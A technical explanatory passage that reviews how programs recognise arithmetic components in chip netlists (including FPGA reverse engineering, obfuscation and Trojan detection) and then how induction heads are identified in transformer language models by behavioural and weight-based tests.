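When optimisation leaves no cut that exposes an adder, BoolE, a program by Yin and colleagues, can often recover the adder by rewriting the logic. Ordinary rewriting replaces one expression with another, so an unhelpful early step can prevent a useful one later. BoolE avoids this by keeping every version it finds in a data structure called an e-graph.

An e-graph groups expressions known to be equal into classes. Each operand of an expression is a class rather than a particular expression, so if x has ten known forms and y has ten, storing x AND y once covers a hundred combinations. Each rewrite rule adds new forms without deleting the old ones. Applying the rules until they add nothing new is called equality saturation. BoolE stops early to save time, running ten rounds of 68 general rules, such as ab = ba, and then three rounds of 119 rules that recognise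 XOR and majority.

One of the recognition rules covers a majority function built without any OR gates:

```
  (a'·(b·c)')' · (b'·c')'
= (a + b·c) · (b + c)
= a·b + a·c + b·c
```

A truth table would also recognise this function if a, b and c all existed as wires, but an e-graph can contain expressions for signals that have no wire in the netlist. If the optimiser has removed one of an adder's inputs, rewriting the surrounding logic may recreate that input.

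BoolE adds each full adder it finds to the e-graph. To turn the e-graph back into an ordinary netlist, it then chooses one expression from each class. It tries to choose the combination with the most full adders, and it always takes the sum and carry of an adder together.

Yin and colleagues then gave the rewritten netlists to the verification program RevSCA-2.0. Without BoolE, RevSCA-2.0 took nine hours to verify an optimised 24-bit array multiplier, and its largest polynomial had almost 8.8 million terms. With BoolE, the largest polynomial had 629 terms, and both programs together took 11.5 seconds.

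BoolE made a clearer difference on wider circuits. Without it, the largest polynomial roughly doubled with each extra bit of width from 12 to 24 bits, and every multiplier wider than 24 bits exceeded the 72-hour time limit. With BoolE, even the 128-bit multiplier finished in a little over nine hours.

These verification tests covered only one kind of array multiplier. The recognition rules came from the same families of multipliers that Yin and colleagues used to test the search for full adders, so BoolE might recover fewer adders from a chip with a different structure.

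### Matching against a whole multiplier

Chen and colleagues take the opposite approach and put complete multipliers in the library. For each width, they verified 64 reference multipliers in advance. Given an unknown multiplier, their program ReVEAL predicts its design, picks the reference circuits that fit best, and uses SAT-based methods to check whether one of them computes the same function.

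The prediction comes partly from a graph neural network, which passes information between connected gates to classify the circuit. To keep the problem small, ReVEAL uses the logic behind the eight lowest output bits to identify how the circuit adds up its rows, and the logic near the eight highest to identify the final adder. Its top prediction for the final adder was correct 85% of the time, and the correct type was among its top three 98% of the time.

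A good guess matters because equivalence checkers work much faster on circuits with similar structures. They look for wires inside the two circuits that always carry the same value, then merge them step by step from the inputs to the outputs. Chen and colleagues checked one optimised 64-bit multiplier against several references that differed only in the final adder. The reference with the matching adder took 3 seconds. Some with other adders took hardly longer, but one with a carry look-ahead adder took 5,083 seconds. When the reference used the wrong design for adding up the rows, the check usually timed out. So although the test is purely functional in principle, it depends in practice on having a reference with roughly the right structure.

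ReVEAL solved 255 of 256 optimised multipliers with 64 or 128 bits, while DynPhaseOrderOpt, the best of the algebraic tools compared, solved 191. But Chen and colleagues had trained ReVEAL's neural network on narrower multipliers from the same generators, optimised with the same commands. An analyst would rarely know which commands had produced a recovered chip.

Li and colleagues provide a broader comparison of algebraic tools, though they didn't include ReVEAL. They tested four programs on 310 multipliers with 64 bits, first as generated and then after each of two ABC optimisation commands, resyn3 and dc2:

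| Program | As generated | After resyn3 | After dc2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arisca | 310 | 277 | 222 |
| DynPhaseOrderOpt | 299 | 272 | 222 |
| RevSCA-2.0 | 245 | 216 | 170 |
| AMulet 2.2 | 243 | 23 | 7 |

AMulet replaces the final adder with a simpler one before rewriting, so it does badly when optimisation makes the adder's boundary hard to find. Arisca, which Li and colleagues wrote, runs several configurations in parallel and stops when one succeeds. It used seven configurations on the 310 unoptimised circuits, and none was the fastest on more than 82. Even so, 88 multipliers remained unsolved after dc2 optimisation.

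Every circuit in these tests was an isolated multiplier with its input and output words already in order. In a netlist recovered from a chip, an analyst would have to find the multiplier's boundary and the order of its output bits before using any of these programs. A dense region of full adders would be a good place to start looking.

Arisca can also check other combinations of addition and multiplication. The user writes a formula such as [4]\*[3]+[7], which means a 4-bit number times a 3-bit number, plus a 7-bit number. The program turns this into a polynomial and compares it with the circuit. In 2.4 seconds, it verified a circuit that multiplies 63-bit and 65-bit numbers and adds a 128-bit number. A library of such formulas could cover many arithmetic units without a separate reference circuit for each design.

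How a program chooses between overlapping adders also affects the algebra. If a wire inside a full adder also feeds logic elsewhere, Arisca labels the smaller parts instead of the full adder. This keeps the half adders, which the program needs to remove vanishing terms. On one benchmark set, Arisca found an average of 1,125 half adders and 2,343 full adders per circuit, while a widely used library that looks for full adders first found 1,022 and 2,395.

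Mistakes at this stage can make a correct multiplier look faulty. Li et al. and Chen et al. both found that RevSCA-2.0 reported some correct multipliers as buggy because the step that extracts the adders sometimes changed the circuit's function.

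## How much of a real chip does library matching explain?

Library matching has labelled between about a third and all of the gates in whole designs. It works best on circuits that are mostly arithmetic and storage, and worst where irregular control logic takes up much of the space. There is much less evidence on how many of the labels are right than on how many gates receive one.

### Eight netlists and a system-on-chip

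Subramanyan and colleagues ran their full set of searches on eight netlists, including a floating-point unit, the oc8051 microcontroller, a router, a voting machine and a 16-bit processor. They synthesised all eight with a commercial library of 45-nanometre cells. Coverage, the share of gates placed in a labelled module, ranged from 45% to 93%.

Coverage was above 70% for the three largest netlists, and highest for the processor. These designs process wide words, so the same one-bit slice occurs many times. In the smaller designs, more of the gates are control logic, which rarely repeats. The researchers aimed to match only the parts that store and process data, so they never expected to reach 100%.

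Their largest test case was a confidential system-on-chip, a chip that combines several cores. It had 375,090 combinational elements and 34,318 latches, which store bits much as flip-flops do. The researchers also had a datasheet with a short description of each of the seven cores.

More than half of the combinational elements were buffers, delays and pairs of inverters that cancel out. They had no logical effect and were presumably there for electrical reasons. Removing them left 168,730 combinational elements. The researchers then divided the chip into its cores for the counter search. Each core had its own reset input, so they assigned each latch, and the logic feeding it, to the core whose reset signal could reach that latch. Only 176 gates fell into more than one core. About 5% fell into none, and these probably connect the cores to one another.

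The program covered 68% of the simplified chip in slightly over two hours. Some of this came from a search written for this chip alone. One core drove a display, so the researchers knew it must contain a framebuffer, the memory that holds the picture. They searched for the logic that reads this memory and found a single structure of more than 12,000 gates, about 7% of the simplified chip. The general library alone might therefore have covered closer to 61%.

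### Why coverage isn't accuracy

A program could reach 100% coverage with a library that contains only single gates, but the analyst would learn nothing from the labels, even though they would all be correct. Coverage also counts gates with misleading labels. If a program merges two unrelated multiplexers because they share a select wire, all their gates still count as covered.

Researchers need the original design to measure accuracy. Subramanyan and colleagues report only coverage, although several of their test designs are open source, so they could have compared the labels with the code.

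In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2024) report both coverage and accuracy for one task, working out the order of the bits in each word. On a set of open-source designs, their program found an order for 86% of the words on average. Of the orders they could check against names left by the synthesis tool, 97% were correct.

They couldn't do the same for multiplexers because there is no definite list of multiplexers to check against. Designers rarely write one explicitly. The synthesis tool usually creates it from a conditional statement and may combine it with other logic.

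### An FPGA from the iPhone 7

Klix and colleagues also analysed a commercial product, a small FPGA in the iPhone 7 that Apple calls Maggie. They found its configuration file, unencrypted, in the phone's publicly available firmware. They knew from patents and leaked circuit diagrams that the chip controls the part that makes the phone vibrate, but not how.

An FPGA builds most of its logic from look-up tables, small memories that each store a truth table. Maggie's netlist had 5,046 gates, including 3,241 look-up tables, 1,342 flip-flops and 422 ready-made carry gates. The researchers first split many of the look-up tables into multiplexers and simple gates and removed buffers and duplicates, which brought the total to 5,496.

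To find arithmetic, their program went through four steps:

1. It followed connected carry gates to find each carry chain.
2. It added the logic around the chain, in several versions, because control wires can change what the chain computes.
3. It used the pins of the carry gates to work out which wires belonged to which number, and in what order.
4. It passed each version to a solver, which compared it with formulas such as A + B, A − B and A + n, where n is a constant.

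A counter that goes up by one, for example, matches A + n with n = 1. The solver covers every possible value of A and B, so a match proves that the candidate computes the formula, but not that the researchers have drawn its boundary where the designer did.

The results, including the gates that the researchers classified by hand, were:

| Structure | Number found | Gates | How found |
|---|---|---|---|
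| Arithmetic | 35 | 692 | automatically |
| Registers | 118 | 1,342 | automatically |
| Multiplexers | 160 | 1,217 | automatically |
| Other data-processing logic | not given | 688 | by hand |
| Control logic | not given | 631 | by hand |

Together these make 4,570 gates, or 83% of the total. The automatic searches account for 59%, and the arithmetic that the solver checked against a library accounts for only 13%. The registers include every flip-flop on the chip, so that row shows only that the program sorted the flip-flops into groups. "Control logic" describes the role some gates play rather than a function.

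The researchers had no source code to check these groups against, so they tested the final result. They put a custom circuit board between Maggie and the phone, recorded the signals going in and out, and replayed the inputs in a simulation of the netlist. Almost all the data processing turned out to happen in four ready-made blocks, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The researchers traced which data reached each block at each step and wrote a Python program that does the same calculations. Its outputs agreed with the recorded ones.

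A signal-processing expert then studied the Python program. It describes a controller that uses sensor readings to keep the vibrating part close to a planned movement.

This success came more from simulation than from library matching. The four arithmetic blocks are a standard part of the FPGA, so the researchers didn't have to search for them, and the recorded signals let them avoid untangling the control logic. They had tried, but more than 5,000 gates were all connected through feedback loops. Matching did help, because it let them follow numbers through the simulation instead of individual bits.

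The work took months, much of it spent building tools. Klix and colleagues then automated more of the process and tried it on a Hilbert transformer, a signal-processing circuit whose source code they had. The program identified all 17 carry chains as seven additions and ten subtractions, assigned over 95% of the gates to words, and got every bit order right. This took a few days. The circuit has only about a thousand gates and resembles Maggie, so it is a favourable test.

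### Other designs on FPGAs

Narayanan and colleagues tested a wider range of designs. They measured the share of gates inside any module whose boundary their program had drawn, and the share inside a module it could also name. The second figure ranged from 34% to 100% across eleven designs, with an average of 56%. Seven of them were:

| Design | Gates | In any module | In a named component |
|---|---|---|---|
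| Hilbert transformer | 817 | 100% | 100% |
| Edge detector for images | 12,588 | 82% | 73% |
| Floating-point unit | 2,466 | 92% | 63% |
| M1 processor | 4,284 | 72% | 53% |
| Polar coordinate converter | 1,602 | 100% | 48% |
| AES encryption | 7,676 | 39% | 39% |
| LXP32 processor | 3,325 | 76% | 34% |

The two columns need to be separate because the program placed every gate of the coordinate converter in a module but could name the function of only about half of them. Counters, shift registers and plain registers make up roughly half of the 56% average, and most of these are plain registers, which are easy to find if their flip-flops share control signals.

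Klix and colleagues report a more demanding figure, the share of combinational gates that a solver has confirmed as arithmetic. It averaged 32%, ranging from 1% for a processor called ibex to 91% for the Hilbert transformer. Across the test designs, the solver confirmed a function for 94% of the carry chains, so a program can recognise almost every adder it comes across and still explain very little of a processor.

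The processor with 93% coverage in the earlier study seems to contradict this. One likely reason is that a processor's register file in an ordinary chip netlist consists of many flip-flops and multiplexers, all of which count as covered once the program recognises the file. On an FPGA, ready-made memory blocks can do the same job with far fewer elements.

The share of a chip that library matching explains depends on the tools and parts used to build the design, as well as on the design itself. For the same source code, a circuit that computes the hash function SHA-256, Klix and colleagues confirmed 10% of the combinational gates as arithmetic on one manufacturer's FPGA and 27% on another's.

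### What the search misses

Some failures come from gaps in the library. Narayanan and colleagues attribute many of their unidentified carry chains to structures that matched no library entry. The framebuffer logic in the system-on-chip also had no general entry until the researchers wrote a search for it. Karadağ and colleagues describe another response to incomplete libraries, which is to train neural networks on labelled examples to predict which kind of operation each gate belongs to.

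Matching sometimes fails even when the library has the right entry. Narayanan and colleagues could not find the arithmetic logic units in the two processors in the table, because the logic between registers didn't have the expected shape of two input words and one output word. When they used the correct boundary, the solver identified the unit's operations. Synthesis had mixed the unit with the surrounding logic, and the program had no reliable way to separate them. Klix and colleagues had the same trouble with the 6% of carry chains they couldn't confirm, which were closely interwoven with other logic.

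Errors in the recovered netlist are a separate problem. Suppose a 32-bit adder, with columns numbered 0 to 31, has one misread wire in column 16. A program that chains one-bit matches would report a 16-bit adder and a 15-bit adder with a gap between them, and an analyst could probably guess what had happened. A solver that compares the whole circuit with A + B would reject the circuit.

Errors like this are hard to avoid when analysts photograph a chip layer by layer. FPGA netlists usually have fewer errors because they come from a file. But 36 wires in Maggie's netlist had a missing source or destination, because the public database used to decode such files was incomplete. The researchers repaired them by hand once they understood the surrounding circuits well enough to see where the wires should go.

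An exact check also fails if the arithmetic itself is inexact. Some designers save power by using adders that are only approximately right. One simple version adds the upper columns normally but replaces the lowest four with OR gates and passes no carry out of them. For any two whole numbers,

a + b = (a OR b) + (a AND b)

where OR and AND work on each column separately. The approximate adder leaves out the last term for the lowest four columns. Its answer is correct only when none of those columns contains two 1s, which is true of 81 of the 256 combinations. The error is never more than 15, which may not matter in a 32-bit number that represents sound or movement.

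A solver would reject this circuit as an exact adder because it gives the wrong answer for 1 + 1. A search for one-bit slices could still find a normal 28-bit adder in the upper columns. Recognising the whole circuit would require either a library entry for this particular approximation or a rule for accepting near matches.

Ordinary signal processing causes a milder form of the problem. Klix and colleagues found that Maggie contains saturation stages, which replace any result too large for the word with the largest number it can hold. An adder followed by such a stage outputs A + B except when the sum overflows, so a candidate that would pass the check as an adder alone fails when it includes the next few gates.

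### Circuits designed to resist the search

Designers can also hide components. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Component Recovery in Protected Netlist Circuit Designs* (2022), Mcdonald, Parnell and colleagues tested four ways to do this. They started with four circuits of fewer than 100 gates, built from a library of fourteen components such as adders, decoders and multiplexers. They tried to recover the hidden components using White's enumeration method and six extensions of it.

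The protection methods all preserve what the circuit computes:

- Random replacement repeatedly picks a group of gates and substitutes a larger group with the same function.
- Boundary blurring changes a gate at the edge of a component, for example from NAND to NOR, and adds logic further on to correct the result.
- Component fusion redraws the boundaries so that each new block contains parts of several components, then synthesises each block again.
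- Component encryption scrambles the signals that pass between components.

Scrambling targets the assumption that a component's inputs exist as wires. Suppose one component sends bits u and v to the next. A protected version could send u XOR v and v instead. The second component can recover u by XORing the two, but if synthesis merges this step with the rest of its logic, no wire carries u. A search then finds no cut on which the component computes its usual function.

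The table gives the results for the better setting of each method. The total of 252 counts components over all the search methods.

| Protection | Components hidden, out of 252 | Growth in circuit size | Growth in search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 145 | 15.9 times | 846 times |
| Boundary blurring | 242 | 11.9 times | 240 times |
| Component fusion | 238 | 16.7 times | 12 times |
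| Component encryption | 244 | 11.2 times | 4.5 times |

Random replacement is the least effective, probably because it ignores where the components are. The other methods target component boundaries, and each hides at least 94% of the components.

Expanding a circuit to eleven times its original size would be far too expensive for most whole chips, though a designer might accept the cost for one small, secret block. The experiment also tested only one family of searches. Mcdonald and colleagues didn't try cut-based matching, which ignores changes to the gates inside a cut and might recover some of the components that random replacement hid.

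### When a few matches are enough

Subramanyan and colleagues argue that an analyst looking for a hardware Trojan doesn't need to identify every gate. A Trojan triggered by a rare sequence of inputs has to detect the sequence and then interfere with the data. Both tasks usually need common parts such as counters, decoders and multiplexers, which a general library already contains.

One example is a Trojan planted in the oc8051 microcontroller. If the processor executes five XOR instructions in a row, the Trojan zeroes every result that the arithmetic unit sends to the accumulator, the processor's main working register. The searches found the extra counter that counts the XOR instructions, a group of gates that can zero the arithmetic unit's output, and decoders that connect the counter to those gates.

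An analyst could work out the rest. The program has already labelled the adder and subtractor, and the accumulator is the register that receives their outputs. A counter that can permanently force this register to zero has no obvious legitimate purpose, so the analyst could see that something is wrong without knowing what the counter counts.

The second Trojan, in the voting machine, gives all later votes to a chosen candidate after a secret sequence of seven key presses. The searches found an extra register and a multiplexer that selects between that register and the voter's button. The design contains few multiplexers, so this one would probably stand out.

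Partial results can also help explain the gates around them. In the router, two of the counters the program found marked the front and back of a data queue, which helped the researchers understand the unlabelled logic that reads and writes the queue.

The Trojan results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than a blind test would give. The researchers designed the Trojans themselves and could compare each infected netlist with a clean one. They describe how an analyst would probably find the malicious logic, but they didn't give the netlists to anyone who was unaware of it. An analyst without a clean copy would also have to notice that one of several counters was suspicious, since the search had already found five in the oc8051.

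High coverage can't rule out a Trojan either. Mcdonald and colleagues say these Trojans use no more than 50 to 60 gates. If a program covered 93% of a 10,000-gate design, the remaining 700 gates could hold more than ten Trojans of that size.

### The state of the research in 2026

The review by Karadağ and colleagues suggests that published results often come from easier conditions than an analyst would face. Almost all the netlist methods they surveyed assume an error-free netlist. Some also assume that another program has already divided the circuit into modules, or that the analyst knows which wire corresponds to which input of the library component. Others have been tried only on unoptimised circuits or purely arithmetic ones.

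The methods are also difficult to combine, because they may expect different kinds of input or depend on thresholds that someone has to adjust by hand for each design. Most of the research concerns the early steps, in which a program groups gates and labels the groups. Much less concerns turning the labelled modules into a description of what the chip does. For the last step, interpreting that description, Karadağ and colleagues found only proposals for manual work by experts, as in the Maggie study.

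Few of these results are easy to check. Five of the 30 released collections of software, data or other materials were inaccessible, and only six of the 20 available tools ran without problems. The reviewers could test only 18 papers and reproduced the main results of seven.

The other eleven weren't necessarily wrong, because most of those attempts failed for lack of materials. The Maggie study is one of the seven successes, but three of its authors also worked on the review.

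Karadağ and colleagues recommend testing every method on a shared set of complex netlists, with realistic errors and several kinds of optimisation. Programs could then be compared directly. At present, the difference between 93% coverage in one study and 34% in another may be due as much to the choice of circuits as to the quality of the search.

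## How is an induction head recognised in an unfamiliar model?

An induction head promotes the token that followed the current token's last occurrence. Researchers usually recognise one by its behaviour, much as Boolean matching recognises a gate by its truth table. They give the model the same sequence of random tokens twice in one input and measure which heads, during the second copy, attend to the token that followed the current one in the first. This requires only running the model and recording its attention patterns.

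### How two heads complete a repeated pattern

Suppose a text mentions "Grace Hopper" and later reaches "Grace" again, and each word is one token. Predicting "Hopper" takes two heads in different layers, as Elhage and colleagues worked out from the weights of a two-layer model:

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it. The vector at "Hopper" now contains a record that the word before it was "Grace".
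2. In the later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "Grace", with these records at every earlier position. Only the record at "Hopper" matches, so most of the head's attention goes there.
3. The induction head copies the identity of "Hopper" to the current position in a form that raises its logit, the model's score for "Hopper" as the next token.

A single layer isn't enough for an induction head, because the attention between two tokens depends only on the vectors at those two positions. The vector at "Hopper" contains nothing about "Grace" until another head moves that information there. When the current token has no earlier match, the induction heads in the two-layer model attend to the first token of the text and have little effect.

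Two matrix products describe each head. To work out how much token i should read from token j, the head multiplies one token's vector by a matrix W<sub>Q</sub>, multiplies the other's by W<sub>K</sub>, and takes the dot product of the results:

(W<sub>Q</sub>x<sub>i</sub>) · (W<sub>K</sub>x<sub>j</sub>) = x<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup> W<sub>QK</sub> x<sub>j</sub>, where W<sub>QK</sub> = W<sub>Q</sub><sup>T</sup>W<sub>K</sub>

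The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The other product, W<sub>OV</sub> = W<sub>O</sub>W<sub>V</sub>, determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to.

In an induction head, W<sub>QK</sub> compares the current token with the record of each earlier token's predecessor. If the token at the matching position is "Hopper", its identity has almost no effect on this comparison. It matters only for W<sub>OV</sub>, which raises the logit for "Hopper".

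### The test on repeated random tokens

Repeated random tokens are a useful test because only the repetition makes the next token predictable. On ordinary text, a simpler head might attend to any earlier word that could plausibly come next. This would often be the same word an induction head attends to, so the two would be hard to tell apart.

The test has four steps:

1. Draw a string of random tokens and write it out twice.
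2. Run the model and record every head's attention pattern.
3. For each token in the second copy, find the attention weight on the token that followed its first occurrence. The average of these weights is the prefix-matching score.
4. Convert the head's output directly into logits, and measure how much of the increase goes to the token the head attended to. This gives the copying score.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) uses a version of the test with a random string of 50 tokens, r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>50</sub>, followed by its copy, r'<sub>1</sub> to r'<sub>50</sub>. Yin and Steinhardt add up the attention from each r'<sub>i</sub> to r<sub>i+1</sub>, average over 1,000 random strings, and divide by the total attention to get a score between 0 and 1.

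Four tokens are enough for an example:

```
position:   1      2      3      4      5      6      7      8
token:      lamp   seven  blue   fork   lamp   seven  blue   fork
```

Suppose a head's W<sub>QK</sub> gives a score of 4 to a matching position and 0 to every other. At the second "lamp", the head can read five tokens, including "lamp" itself. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weight on "seven" is e<sup>4</sup> / (e<sup>4</sup> + 4) = 54.6 / 58.6 = 0.93. The other three weights follow in the same way:

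| Current token | Token to attend to | Tokens it can read | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp (5) | seven (2) | 5 | 0.93 |
| seven (6) | blue (3) | 6 | 0.92 |
| blue (7) | fork (4) | 7 | 0.90 |
| fork (8) | lamp (5) | 8 | 0.89 |

The prefix-matching score is the average, 0.91. A perfect previous-token head would score 0 here because it always attends to the wrong position. A head that spread its attention evenly would score 0.16, but only about 0.01 with a string of 50 tokens, so longer strings make it easier to distinguish from an induction head.

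To calculate the copying score, suppose the vocabulary contains only "lamp", "seven", "blue" and "fork". At the second "lamp", the head attends to "seven" and changes the four logits by 0, 7, 3 and −2 respectively. Subtracting the mean, 2, leaves −2, 5, 1 and −4. The positive values add up to 6, and "seven" accounts for 5 of that. The score rescales this share, 5/6, so that 1 means the head raises only the attended token and −1 means it raises only others, which gives 2 × 5/6 − 1 ≈ 0.67.

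Neither score is enough by itself. Elhage and colleagues judged from the weights that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads, although such a model can't contain an induction head. Some heads in larger models attend to the right token but lower its logit.

### The study that defined the test

These two scores come from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which defines an induction head as any head that shows both prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens. The definition had to work in large models, where analysing the weights was too complicated.

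Olsson and colleagues applied the test to 34 transformers, ranging from one-layer models without MLPs to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. Induction heads appeared in all the ordinary models with more than one layer. They formed abruptly, early in training, as the models became much better at using context. Olsson's team measured the use of context by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) and then stayed roughly constant.

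To check whether induction heads caused the improvement, the researchers changed the architecture so that each position's key could include information from the token before it, which made the previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models showed the sudden improvement, which ordinary one-layer models never did.

Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the benefit from context came from induction heads. Doing this for their largest models would have taken too much compute, so the evidence there is only correlational. They nevertheless proposed, as a preliminary hypothesis, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size.

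For library matching, the more useful result is that so many models contained a part that passed the same test. However, most of the 34 models came from the same laboratory's model series, and those trained on the same dataset were given it in the same order, so the sample was less varied than its size might suggest. The study also trained each model only once, so it couldn't show whether induction heads recur in retrained copies. The test has since worked on other models. In a comment published with the paper, Tom Lieberum reports likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which other organisations trained. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) measures both scores in the 66-billion-parameter model OPT-66B.

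### How high a score counts as a match

The heads are already separate, so a program can score all of them without enumerating cuts. Unlike a Boolean match, which is either right or wrong, a head's score can fall anywhere on a scale. Olsson and colleagues found a clear group of high-scoring heads, though the separation was sharper in their small models than in the large ones.

Researchers use different cutoffs for induction heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) uses only the prefix-matching score, on the grounds that many irrelevant heads also copy. A cutoff of 0.3 selects about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, where the highest scores reach 0.98. Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2% of heads in each model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) requires a head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to be above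 the 95th percentile for both prefix matching and copying, which leaves 7 of 1,024 heads. In a model of that size, the first rule would select about 30 heads and the second about 20.

Percentile cutoffs are convenient for comparing groups of heads, but they are a poor way to find out whether a model contains any induction heads, because some heads always fall in the top 2%, even in a one-layer model. The 2026 rule is stricter because it requires two high scores. Still, about 51 heads exceed each cutoff, so two or three would exceed both even if the scores were unrelated. A fixed cutoff such as 0.3 avoids this problem, but its value is arbitrary.

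The 2026 paper also shows that a failed match to a library entry can be useful. It identifies ten "opinion heads", which become active when the prompt suggests an answer, and tests whether they are ordinary induction heads copying the suggestion. None exceeds both cutoffs, and their copying scores are close to those expected of heads that don't copy.

The score also depends on details of the test. Olsson and colleagues put a special start token before the string when measuring prefix matching, because otherwise some heads that match prefixes on real text would have scored far too low. They forgot the token in the copying test. Some researchers also multiply each attention weight by the size of the vector the head would copy, so that attention to an unimportant token counts for less. A truth table has no such settings because it includes every possible input.

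### Finding an induction head from its weights

A researcher can also look for induction heads without running any test strings. For copying, the relevant matrix is

C = W<sub>U</sub> W<sub>OV</sub> W<sub>E</sub>

where W<sub>E</sub> turns tokens into vectors and W<sub>U</sub> turns vectors into logits. Each entry of C shows how much attending to one token changes the logit of another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, C has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers summarise it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvalue λ is a number for which some combination of tokens v satisfies Cv = λv. If λ is positive, attending to that combination promotes the same combination.

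One summary measure is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) explains that an ideal copying head scores 1 on this measure. A random matrix should score near 0.

For prefix matching, the information about a token's predecessor reaches the induction head through a previous-token head, so the matrix has to include that head's W<sub>OV</sub>:

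P = W<sub>E</sub><sup>T</sup> W<sub>QK</sub> W<sub>OV</sub><sup>prev</sup> W<sub>E</sub>

Positive eigenvalues of P indicate that the score is high when the current token matches the recorded predecessor. Olsson and colleagues combined the contributions of all earlier heads, giving more weight to those that attend more consistently to the previous token. In their small models without MLPs, both weight-based measures agreed well with the behavioural scores.

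Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee copying, though. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the matrix

```
C = | -1  -2 |
    |  3   4 |
```

The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive. But the entries in its first column are −1 and 3, so attending to token 1 lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the other token's by 3. Elhage and colleagues, who proposed the eigenvalue test, warn about cases like this and treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence rather than proof.

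MLPs are a bigger problem in practice. The matrices C and P cover only the direct paths from tokens to heads and from heads to logits, but in a full-sized model, MLPs can change the information along the way.

The weight-based test can also miss an induction head that works differently. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, whose residual stream includes information about each token's position. An earlier head attends from the current token to its previous occurrence and copies that position. The induction head then shifts the position forward by one and attends there. If "Grace" occurred at position 12, for example, the head attends to position 13. This mechanism doesn't use a previous-token head, so P would not detect it, but the induction head could still pass the behavioural test. A structural search for adders likewise misses a circuit that computes the carry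 with an unfamiliar arrangement of gates.

### Why the raw weights can't be compared

It might seem simpler to save the weights of one induction head and search other models for similar numbers. This doesn't work because many different sets of weights describe the same head. For any invertible matrix M, one can replace W<sub>Q</sub> with MW<sub>Q</sub> and W<sub>K</sub> with M<sup>−T</sup>W<sub>K</sub> (M<sup>−T</sup> is the inverse of M, transposed). The changes cancel:

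(MW<sub>Q</sub>)<sup>T</sup>(M<sup>−T</sup>W<sub>K</sub>) = W<sub>Q</sub><sup>T</sup>M<sup>T</sup>M<sup>−T</sup>W<sub>K</sub> = W<sub>Q</sub><sup>T</sup>W<sub>K</sub>

For example, if a query is (3, 1) and a key is (2, 5), their dot product is 6 + 5 = 11. Doubling the first entry of every query and halving the first entry of every key gives (6, 1) and (1, 5), whose dot product is still 11. The same kind of offsetting change can be made to W<sub>V</sub> and W<sub>O</sub>.

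Rotary position encoding, which the Llama models use, restricts M. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. M leaves the attention scores unchanged at every distance between tokens only if it rotates and scales each pair separately. For a head with 128-entry queries, that normally leaves 128 free numbers in M instead of 16,384, which still allows infinitely many choices.

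The order of heads within a layer is also arbitrary because the layer adds their outputs together. A layer with 32 heads has about 2.6 × 10<sup>35</sup> possible orders, so head 5 in one model has no particular connection to head 5 in another.

Every M gives the same product W<sub>QK</sub>, so multiplying it out removes the dependence on M. In Boolean matching, a canonical form similarly removes the dependence on input order.

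The product still isn't comparable between models, because a rotation R of the whole residual stream turns W<sub>QK</sub> into RW<sub>QK</sub>R<sup>T</sup> without changing what the head does. The matrices C and P avoid this problem because their rows and columns correspond to tokens, but comparing them entry by entry requires the two models to have the same vocabulary.

Even after all these corrections, two trained heads would almost never have exactly equal matrices. A program can look up a Boolean function in an index, but for heads it would have to measure similarity, and someone would have to choose a cutoff for what counts as a match. Behavioural scores also need a cutoff, but they don't require aligning the weights.

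### Heads that do more than the test measures

A head can pass the test on random tokens and do something more elaborate on ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues give three examples from their 40-layer model:

| What the head does on ordinary text | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats earlier text word for word | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Helps translate between English, French and German | 0.85 | 0.20 |
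| Matches lines that belong to the same category | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The last head was tested on made-up lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon on a new line, the head directs about 65% of its attention to the right places in earlier lines of the same category, even though the words differ. It scores higher on prefix matching than the head that copies text literally. The translation head has a low copying score, probably because the test measures only a head's direct effect on the prediction, and later layers process this head's output first.

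"Induction head" is therefore a correct but incomplete label for these heads, much as "adder" was for the comparator in c2670. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* similarly concludes that the OPT-66B heads that matter most for its language tasks must do much more than match prefixes and copy.

Even in a tiny model, the label can leave out part of what a head does. In another comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes replacing an induction head's attention with a simple rule for exact matches. The rule recovered about 65% of the performance that the model lost without the head. Extending the rule to also match on the two preceding tokens recovered another 10%, which left about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained.

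The test can also miss related heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes concept induction heads, which copy whole words rather than single tokens. A model may split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". When the word is about to be repeated, an ordinary induction head attends to the earlier "w", the token to be copied next, while a concept induction head attends to "wing", the last token, where models tend to store the whole word's meaning.

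To find these heads, the researchers put a multi-token word after a string of random tokens, then repeated the random tokens. They recorded each head's output just before the word was due to appear again. They then inserted that output into a run of the model on a prompt without the word and measured whether it raised the probability of the word's second token. A head that copies only one token at a time should have little effect on that probability.

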